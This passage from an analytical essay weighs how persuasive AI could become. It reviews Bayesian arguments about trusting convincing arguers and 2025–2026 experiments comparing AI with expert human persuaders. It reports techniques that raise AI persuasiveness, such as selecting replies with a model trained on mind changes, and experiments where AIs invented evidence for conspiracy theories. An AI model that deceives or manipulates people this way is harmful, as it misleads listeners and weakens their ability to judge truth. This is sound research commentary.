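Disagreement with the listener can also give a persuader a reason to offer evidence. In an example from Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, a politician can run a policy trial that might make a bureaucrat work harder. Bad news changes the bureaucrat's effort more than good news does, so no trial helps the politician if the two start with the same beliefs. But a politician who is more optimistic than the bureaucrat expects the results, on average, to make the bureaucrat more optimistic, and that may be enough to make the trial worthwhile.

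### What it is worth to feel convinced

Listeners can partly fill the gap in the theory by treating their own reaction as evidence. Suppose someone follows an argument to the end, finds no flaw in it, and feels convinced. They can ask how likely this would be if the conclusion were true, and how likely if it were false.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone argues for it. One arguer convinces the listener 60% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false, so this arguer convinces the listener of 60 true claims and 90 false ones. Being convinced should therefore raise the listener's probability to 60 out of 150, or 40%. A far more persuasive arguer succeeds with 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. This arguer convinces the listener of 95 true claims and 810 false ones, so being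 convinced should raise the listener's probability to only about 10.5%.

| Arguer | Convinces when right | Convinces when wrong | Probability after being convinced | Probability after not being convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 10% | 40% | 4.7% |
| Nearly irresistible | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |

The nearly irresistible arguer changes the listener's mind six times as often as the good one, but the listener learns almost nothing from its successes about whether its claims are true. How much they learn depends on the ratio between an arguer's success rate with true claims and its success rate with false ones. That ratio is 6 for the good arguer and about 1.06 for the nearly irresistible one. The listener learns more from the nearly irresistible arguer's rare failures, which cut the probability that the claim is true roughly in half.

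Even a listener who feels convinced by the good arguer should give the claim only a 40% chance of being true, because the claim was unlikely to begin with and the good arguer sometimes makes false claims convincing.

In ordinary life, the ratio is usually well above 1. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) points out that most false claims are hard to argue for convincingly. A convincing argument shows that someone with the arguer's abilities could find one for that claim, which is more often possible when the claim is true. dkl9 adds that a listener who can easily be convinced of false things is "convinced by the wrong things".

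However, a superintelligence could find many more arguments than humans can. It might take only a second to find one that no human could have found and that supports a false conclusion. Another forum writer has turned this concern into a test for any set of rules about how an AI may talk to people, such as a limit of twenty minutes of calm conversation. If an AI that follows the rules can still convince any human of any belief, the rules don't constrain its power, and the conversation is unlikely to lead people to the truth.

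This gives an answer to the puzzle about a superintelligence that talks someone out of believing that AI will wipe out humanity. If it could have persuaded them just as easily whether or not the danger was real, they should go back to roughly the probability they had before the conversation, but this is difficult because they no longer feel any reason to.

### Refusing to be argued into things

Some people respond to this problem by not listening. Scott Alexander defended that response in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, later reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theory of cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them so obviously correct that he couldn't believe he had been so dumb. The replies to the rebuttals seemed just as good, and this continued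 for several more rounds.

He escaped by reading other cranks. Several seemed to have proved their theories, but the theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a shift in the Earth's orbit and a meteor strike all at once. Most of the arguments that had convinced him must therefore be wrong, so in ancient history his feeling of being convinced was worthless. He decided to believe the archaeology professors, and to keep believing them even if someone gave him an argument he couldn't answer.

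Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response, and the calculation above supports him if his assumption is right. When false arguments convince someone as often as true ones, the ratio is 1, and being convinced shouldn't change the probability. Reading rival cranks gave him a crude measure of that ratio. This method requires several arguments that can't all be right, but no knowledge of ancient history.

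A law student commenting on the repost gave an example from American history. Nearly everyone who supported compulsory sterilization, from the Supreme Court down, had what seemed to the student very good arguments. When the Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented. Butler, a Catholic whom the student described as wrong about everything else, gave no reasons. The example shows that someone can be right to resist an argument without being able to answer it, though one could as easily find stubborn judges who were wrong.

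Alexander admits that the policy has a drawback. Only people who still follow arguments to strange conclusions can discover that something everyone believes is wrong, and make that discovery respectable enough for others to consider. He is glad that such people exist, although he thinks they are also more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. In some communities, he notes, "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. Someone there who refuses all weird beliefs will keep trusting horoscopes.

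A listener loses more by ignoring an arguer whose arguments carry more information. Ignoring the good arguer in the table avoids 90 false beliefs but also misses 60 true ones, some of which might matter a great deal. Ignoring the nearly irresistible arguer loses little, because its arguments carry so little information. Alexander applies the policy only in fields he knows little about and where arguments are notoriously deceptive. With a superintelligence, that could come to include almost every field.

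The policy also shifts the problem to deciding whom to trust. Alexander stopped judging arguments about ancient history himself and deferred to professors instead. Kokotajlo quotes Benquo's similar suggestion that people without trusted filters might dismiss elaborate arguments and ask only whether the speaker seems friendly, using signs of group membership that are hard to fake. An AI with a long record of being helpful might pass that test easily, and the professors might come to rely on the AI themselves.

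### Trusting a better reasoner

The opposite response is to welcome the AI's arguments because it knows more and reasons better than we do. On this view, someone who has gone through its arguments carefully and agrees with them has an unusually good reason to believe the conclusion.

A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* held a moral version of this view. The commenter thought if there is a best way to live or run a society, humans can probably grasp only a poor approximation to it. The commenter added that an AI that knew what people think about right and wrong might work out who was correct, and that we might prevent this by constraining it too tightly. Yudkowsky asked what code would be running when the AI judged something to be correct, and where that code would have come from. The commenter replied that if we knew this already, the AI wouldn't be smarter than us.

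The reply is fair, because we often learn from people whose thinking we couldn't reproduce. But we need some other reason to think that the AI's judgments are reliable.

A much more capable AI's opinion can be very good evidence. Suppose an AI argues only for what it believes, and comes to believe 95% of true claims of some kind but only 5% of false ones. If a listener thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, that probability should rise to 68% when the AI sincerely asserts it. This holds even if the AI could convince the listener of anything, because the evidence is that it chose to argue for this claim. Its eloquence adds no further evidence, so the listener could have saved time by asking only for its conclusion.

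The optimistic view therefore depends on the AI being both honest and accurate. A record of correct answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on questions whose answers nobody has ever been able to score.

### Questions without an answer key

Wei Dai thinks we understand how science reaches its conclusions much better than we understand how philosophy does. An experiment can reveal an AI's mistake in chemistry, and a proof-checking program can reveal one in mathematics. But if an AI is wrong about what we owe to future generations, no agreed procedure would show it. Human disagreement wouldn't settle the matter either, because the people who disagree may simply be worse philosophers than the AI.

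The lack of a test for correctness affects training as well as checking. As a commenter on Barnes's report pointed out, asking people whether an argument persuaded them is as easy in philosophy as in any other field, but nobody has a good account of what makes a philosophical argument correct. It is therefore much easier for developers to reward an AI for persuading people than for being right.

In a 2026 podcast from the research group Forethought, the participants discussed whether we could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to judge work beyond our own competence. They also discussed the danger that selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans might lock in something mediocre. Selecting this way would build Alexander's policy into the training of AIs. It would protect people from brilliant nonsense, but it would also block any moral discovery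 as surprising as the abolition of slavery once was.

A well-meaning AI could sincerely argue for a badly mistaken ethical theory, so honesty alone doesn't solve the problem. A forum writer who raised this danger in 2026 thinks ordinary training makes it more likely. A company might try to improve its AI's philosophy by having professional philosophers grade the AI's arguments, and the AI would then learn to produce whatever philosophers find persuasive. Since the AI would believe its own arguments, checking it for lies wouldn't reveal the mistake.

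An AI's sincerity would give listeners little reason to believe its moral claims if it were bad at telling true ones from false ones. Suppose an honest AI accepts 60% of true claims in moral philosophy and 40% of false ones, and convinces its listeners of everything it accepts. If a claim has a 10% chance of being true, learning that the AI has persuaded someone of it raises that chance to only about 14%. The listeners would see an honest, brilliant adviser with a perfect record in science, and would have no way to find out how often it accepts true and false moral claims.

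The same writer looked for a way to make AIs better at being right than at being persuasive. One idea was to have them prove their conclusions, but only some questions allow proof. Another was to penalise an AI during training when people approved of a provably wrong argument. The writer doubted that this would work, and it would also require a supply of provably wrong arguments, which are easiest to find in the subjects where the problem is smallest.

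In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai criticises the idea of a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would settle the big questions before doing anything irreversible. He thinks the idea wrongly implies that people have only lacked time, and that things would turn out fine if aligned AIs sincerely helped us think or did the thinking for us. In his view, humans themselves aren't safe, and can't safely build powerful AIs, oversee them or serve as the standard they are aligned to.

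Wei Dai has put some hope in a better understanding of philosophical method, one convincing enough that nearly everyone would accept it. Another forum writer doubts this is possible, because many people will judge a method by whether it rejects beliefs they already hold. The only way to win them over may be persuasion that would have worked equally well for a different method. Someone else has suggested that there may be no correct method, just as there are no correct preferences. In that case, an AI couldn't be mistaken about ethics in the way Wei Dai fears. But people could still end up with values they would have rejected if they had heard different arguments first, and many would regard that as a loss.

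Most of the disagreement between these responses depends on how often an AI would convince a careful listener of a claim if the claim were false. Alexander's policy is right where this would happen about as often as if the claim were true, while trusting the AI is right where it would hardly ever happen, either because listeners can catch the AI's mistakes or because the AI seldom makes any and doesn't lie. Experiments on whether accurate claims persuade better can help measure this, but only for claims the experimenters already know to be true or false.

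The answer probably depends heavily on the subject. If a superintelligence convinces a mathematician of a theorem, and an independent program has checked the proof, the AI's persuasive skill hardly matters, because it has no effect on the program. No such program exists for checking the claim that human extinction would be no great loss. If the AI convinced the mathematician of that, the mathematician would need some reason to trust its moral judgment that didn't come from finding its arguments convincing.

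## How AI persuaders compare with the best human persuaders

Nobody can yet test a superintelligence on real listeners, but researchers have measured how much existing AIs change people's opinions and compared them with human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven early studies. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), it found that AIs were about as persuasive as people on average. The results varied a lot with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

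### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for much stronger human opponents. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, in which 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations. They published their plans for each experiment before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. Software then paired each participant at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling the participant which. The two exchanged text messages for up to ten turns, typically over about 14 minutes, and the participant rated the position again. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

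Versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini played the AI persuader, with instructions to argue mainly from facts and evidence. The human persuaders came from four groups:

- **Random laypeople** earned £12 an hour, and the most persuasive tenth got £10 extra.
- **Tournament winners** were the best of 1,154 people who had competed over 9,475 earlier conversations.
- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose by vote which ten positions all the persuaders would argue.
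- **Professional canvassers** worked for a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour, and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The top four in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. For each conversation, tournament winners and debaters also earned £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive would earn £7.50.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
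|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

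The coaching tool let debaters read the instructions given to the AI that had beaten them and practise against it. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the participant, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance. The table's last two leads come from separate analyses. When the researchers analysed both experiments together, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it.

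No individual human did better than the AI either. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Each person's estimate was adjusted towards their group's average, because most people had too few conversations for a precise measurement. This adjustment could hide a rare, exceptionally persuasive person. But without it, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16.

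The AI's lead was larger among participants who were initially less favourable to the position. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial ratings and 3.7 at the 75th. Some difference is to be expected, because people who already agree have less room to move. But the result does show that the AI's advantage didn't come mainly from encouraging people who already agreed.

### Speed and volume

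The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The second experiment therefore included an AI restricted to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed.

Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the AI's average so far, and *p* is the share of conversations already completed, the next target is

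(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

If *E* is 51 words and an AI averaged 60 words over the first half of the conversations, its target for the second half would be 42 words.

This restriction removed the AI's whole lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each dropped by about 12 points. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

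Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The AIs used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, so these results don't fit the explanation from an earlier experiment, which had linked an AI's advantage over humans to its emphatic wording.

The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The increase after coaching implies that debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. They matched the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims, so each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive, or something else in their messages made up the difference.

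Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. How strongly they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

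The experiment also slowed the humans down by stopping them from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers did this to keep out AI-written text, but a real campaign worker could have had a file of good answers ready. Canvassers also normally talk to people aloud. AI beat these experts in typed conversation, where its speed is a real advantage, but the researchers didn't test how it would do against them on a doorstep, or against salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

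### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They measured how much a model's size, training aimed at persuasion, instructions, and information about the listener each added to its persuasiveness.

Size here means the amount of computing used in a model's initial training. Models trained with ten times as much computing had an effect about 1.6 points larger. On that trend, gaining another 10 points would take about two million times as much computing. But the trend was unclear among models that companies had trained extensively for conversation. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. That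 difference is larger than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing.

The researchers first trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no clear difference to its persuasiveness. A second method worked better. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for openly available models, and made a small one that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. It added only about 0.6 points for the most advanced commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

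The second method is a simple version of the search Mowshowitz imagines, in which an AI tests many replies on a model of the listener. It looks only one reply ahead, so we can't infer from its modest gains how well a deeper search would work. But the gains do show that records of people changing their minds can train a better persuader, which weakens the objection that an AI couldn't get enough feedback to improve.

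The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use a doorstep campaigning technique based on listening and sharing experiences, was less effective than either.

Personalisation added only about 0.4 points, and no method of personalising added more than 1. Depending on the method, the models had the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes also their age, gender, politics and other details. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of written appeals for donations, messages tailored to the reader's characteristics raised more than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic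 ones in both experiments.

These results count against the claim that an AI could persuade someone much better if it had a file on them. They count less against Datawitch's suggestion that the AI player's personal knowledge helped it win the box game, since a few survey answers are very different from years of private messages. Knowledge of a person may also help more when the AI asks for something personal than when it argues about policy.

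Most of the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but telling the newer GPT-4o to supply facts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version and about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. The extra errors may have been a side effect of making more claims, because telling one model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

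The researchers estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, training, instructions and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### From opinions to actions

Getting someone to agree is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AIs ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants had to sign on a separate website, giving their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

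The conversations that changed opinions the most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinion and on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which combined all the others, including emotional appeals and helping people plan how they would act.

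These correlations are imprecise, because with only fifteen combinations a measured correlation of 0.05 is also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. But the effects on opinion came mainly from people who hadn't supported the cause, and the effects on signing mainly from people who already did. Much of what the AI achieved, then, was getting willing people to do something easy that they hadn't got round to. That could matter a great deal in politics, but it shows little about whether an AI could get people to do something they oppose.

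The final experiment in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. Participants got a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p, so the AI led by 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, gives the lead as 10.8 points, which comes from the paper's first version.

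More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts. Participants also rated the AI more highly than the canvassers on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, though they may just have given high ratings to whoever had convinced them. The money was real, but participants hadn't earned any of it before the study or planned to spend it on something else.

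People also seem easy to influence when choosing between things they don't yet have an opinion about. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 participants each chose one of five books. The share who chose the sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61% across experimental conditions, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. An AI could make a company a lot of money this way without being able to change anyone's firm beliefs.

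### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found that changes persisted after about two weeks, but it had only 47 participants, mostly in their early twenties.

A much longer follow-up came in September 2026, when 2,782 participants from the contests with debaters and canvassers rated the same policy positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable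 effect on how much they gave.

The researchers hadn't planned this follow-up when they began, but it helps to rule out the possibility that participants were only telling them what they seemed to want to hear, since participants would have had little reason to keep doing so months later. If people had accepted the AI's long messages without thinking much about them, its effects should also have faded faster than the humans' did, but they didn't.

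A persuader who can return every month has less need for lasting effects. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains a month later. With monthly conversations, the person would eventually be about 17 points from their original view after each one (10 / (1 − 0.4)) and about 7 points away just before the next. More frequent conversations could move them further. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has shown. People may tire of the subject, or the persuader may run out of new arguments.

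Research on longer contact has mostly measured outcomes other than persuasion. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people talked for a month with AIs designed to seek a relationship with them. The participants' belief that AI is conscious rose by about 5 points, while a single conversation had no clear effect. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people's sense of an AI's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on how long they had used it than on whether it was personalised. This supports Barnes's expectation that time spent together matters, although people can feel close to an AI without accepting its conclusions. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data that could be used to study how opinions change over repeated conversations, from 770 Italian adults who discussed the same topic with an AI in each of four weeks.

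### Outside the experiments

Campaigns that contacted American voters in the last weeks of a general election had an average effect of zero on their votes, and Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic estimate was one vote in 175. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes larger effects from AI conversations in experiments before elections in three countries. About one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, changed their voting intention after a conversation. In the United States, about a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month. If the changed intentions faded at the same rate, about one American participant in 75 would still have switched by then.

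The AI figures come from paid volunteers who said how they intended to vote, while the older experiments mostly tried to reach ordinary voters who hadn't asked to hear from a campaign. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but far smaller than one might expect, given that the AI costs almost nothing to run.

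Tadepalli argues that success in experiments hasn't carried over to the real world. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. So about two or three in every 1,000 targeted voters had a long conversation. Even if one in 25 of them switched their vote, the campaign would have won over about one targeted voter in 10,000. An AI can therefore be very persuasive in conversation and still have no visible effect on an election.

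Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections and did worse than the polls had predicted. But advertisements aren't conversations, and many other things affect an election. He also points out that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience, but that doesn't show how persuasive their messages would have been to people who listened.

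### What follows for the skill ceiling

People who think a far more capable AI could convince almost anyone can now say that it's possible to be more persuasive than the best humans. The AIs beat coached debaters by about 4 points, nearly as much as the 5 points by which coached debaters beat random laypeople. These AIs were also well short of superintelligence.

But the experiments give less support to the reasons that Mowshowitz and others offer. An AI's knowledge and speed clearly helped. Information about the listener added little, and choosing among many possible replies helped advanced models only slightly. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, so there is no sign yet that it understood listeners better than the debaters did.

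The changes were also far smaller than the bold view requires. Even the estimated best combination of methods would move someone who starts at 20 on the scale to about 46, which is still slight disagreement. Some people will have moved much more than average, but the averages don't show how many gave up a firm belief. Tadepalli notes that people who volunteer to discuss politics with a stranger may not hold their views very strongly.

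Sceptics can argue that persuasive skill soon stops helping. World-class debaters with research and practice moved people only about 4 points more than random laypeople did, and eight hours of coaching made no clear difference. The AI tied with the coached debaters when it had the same time and space, which is consistent with this view. Most of the effect disappeared within a year.

Listeners' resistance doesn't easily explain why the best humans did no better. The same kind of listener moved further when an AI presented more information, so part of the limit was how fast human persuaders can think and type. A sceptic could reasonably reply that 14 points is still a low ceiling, but that is a weaker claim than saying the best human persuaders are already near the top.

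People's reading speed also limits how much an AI can gain by making more claims. Cutting the AI from about 37 claims to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by about 4 points. If each tripling adds about the same amount, gaining another 4 points would take about 110 claims in one conversation. At the AI's current number of words per claim, that would be around 6,000 words in 14 minutes, nearly twice as fast as most people read. A superintelligence would therefore need better arguments, or better-chosen ones, rather than more of them. These experiments can't show whether far more persuasive arguments exist, because no persuader in them could have found such arguments.

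These results most strongly support the view that moderate persuasion would be enough. That view requires only that an AI be somewhat more persuasive than people, able to talk to huge numbers of them, and able to talk to them again before the effect wears off. The first condition now holds for typed conversations with willing strangers. The other two depend on whether people choose to keep talking to the AI, as they already do with assistants they find useful. But none of the participants knew their persuader, so the experiments don't test earned trust. An AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

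### Harder tests

An experiment on firm commitments would do most to settle the dispute over the ceiling on persuasion. Researchers could recruit people who have acted on a belief for years, such as long-standing vegetarians or party members, and test whether a persuader can get them to act against it a month later. Coached debaters and successive AI models would have several hours with each person. If both almost always failed, and newer models did no better than older ones, it would be hard to argue that today's results lead towards an AI that can convince almost anyone. If the AIs' success rate rose from one person in 100 to one in five while the debaters' stayed at one in 100, the sceptics' position would be very hard to defend.

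Having both sides speak would be the best test of whether the AI's advantage comes only from word count. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people usually talk at around 150, and an AI that spoke much faster would be hard to follow. If word count is the AI's only advantage, skilled humans should roughly catch up. If the AI still wins by several points, it must be choosing or presenting its arguments better, and that advantage could keep growing as AI improves. Rapport and a trustworthy manner might also help humans more in speech, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video persuaded only slightly better than text and attentive listening added nothing.

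An experiment on long relationships would matter more to the third position. Participants could talk every week for six months with the same AI, the same human, or a different AI each time that knew nothing about them. If the familiar AI's persuasive effect kept growing while that of the unfamiliar AIs levelled off, that would show a relationship adds something beyond repetition. If all three effects levelled off after a few conversations, the danger would come less from AI companions that argue with people than from advisers whose conclusions people accept without an argument.

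## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

The AIs that beat expert debaters argued about policy, where there is often no agreed right answer, so we can't learn from those contests whether an AI would argue as well for a false conclusion. If truth gives an arguer a large advantage, a more persuasive AI will mostly lead people to true beliefs, even if its owner doesn't care what they believe. If the advantage is small, the AI can argue about equally well for any conclusion, and its effects will depend on who uses it.

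*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect true claims to persuade better than false ones, and reasons to expect the opposite. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. But during a conversation, a listener can react only to what looks like evidence, and a persuader who is free to lie can invent whatever would be most convincing.

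### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* compared persuasion toward correct and incorrect answers, using questions whose answers could be checked. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of these, 180 worked alone, and the rest exchanged text messages with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders.

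For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

| Condition | Correct answers | Change from working alone (percentage points) |
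|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude lowered people's accuracy slightly more by arguing for wrong answers than it raised it by arguing for right ones. But people working alone got only about 30% of answers wrong, so truthful persuasion had fewer answers to correct. Relative to the number of answers it could change, truthful persuasion was about twice as effective as false persuasion. It corrected about 41% of the answers people would otherwise have got wrong, while false persuasion spoiled about 22% of those they would have got right.

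That measure probably exaggerates the advantage of truth, because some people already knew the answer and were hard to mislead. If everyone who didn't know guessed, and was right half the time, then 40% of the answers came from knowledge, 30% from lucky guesses and 30% from unlucky ones. Claude corrected 41% of the unlucky guesses and, if it never talked anyone out of an answer they knew, overturned about half of the lucky ones. On those assumptions, truth had no advantage among people who were guessing. The researchers suggest that future studies use questions people get right about half the time, which would leave as much room to mislead people as to correct them.

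They also ran a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, using questions about finance and conspiracy theories instead of forecasts. People working alone got 75.3% right. DeepSeek raised their accuracy by 8.3 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones, but here too accuracy had much more room to fall than to rise.

True claims did gain an advantage over false ones as the quiz went on. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success rate when arguing for right answers didn't clearly fall. The change was larger among quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They followed Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Resisting a human persuader in this way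 had no such effect.

However, Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people had many more chances to catch it than they would with an adviser that seldom lies.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Quiz takers have little attachment to their answers, but people who believe conspiracy theories often care a great deal about those theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a theory and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's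 claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%.

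Two later studies count against the possibility that believers changed their minds because they trusted a machine to be neutral, rather than because of the evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked even when participants thought the AI was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite being seen as AI, not because of it.

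So accurate arguments can change beliefs that people often regard as immune to evidence. But in all these experiments the AI argued only against conspiracy theories, and it might have been just as good at arguing for them.

### Talking people into them

The 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues tested whether an AI could raise as well as lower belief in conspiracy theories among 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 0 to 100 scale. The AI then argued for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. The experiments had no control group because earlier ones of this kind had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true.

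The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the fourth divided participants among four newer models.

| AI | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
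| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After standard GPT-4o presented invented evidence, the participant's rating rose to 99%.

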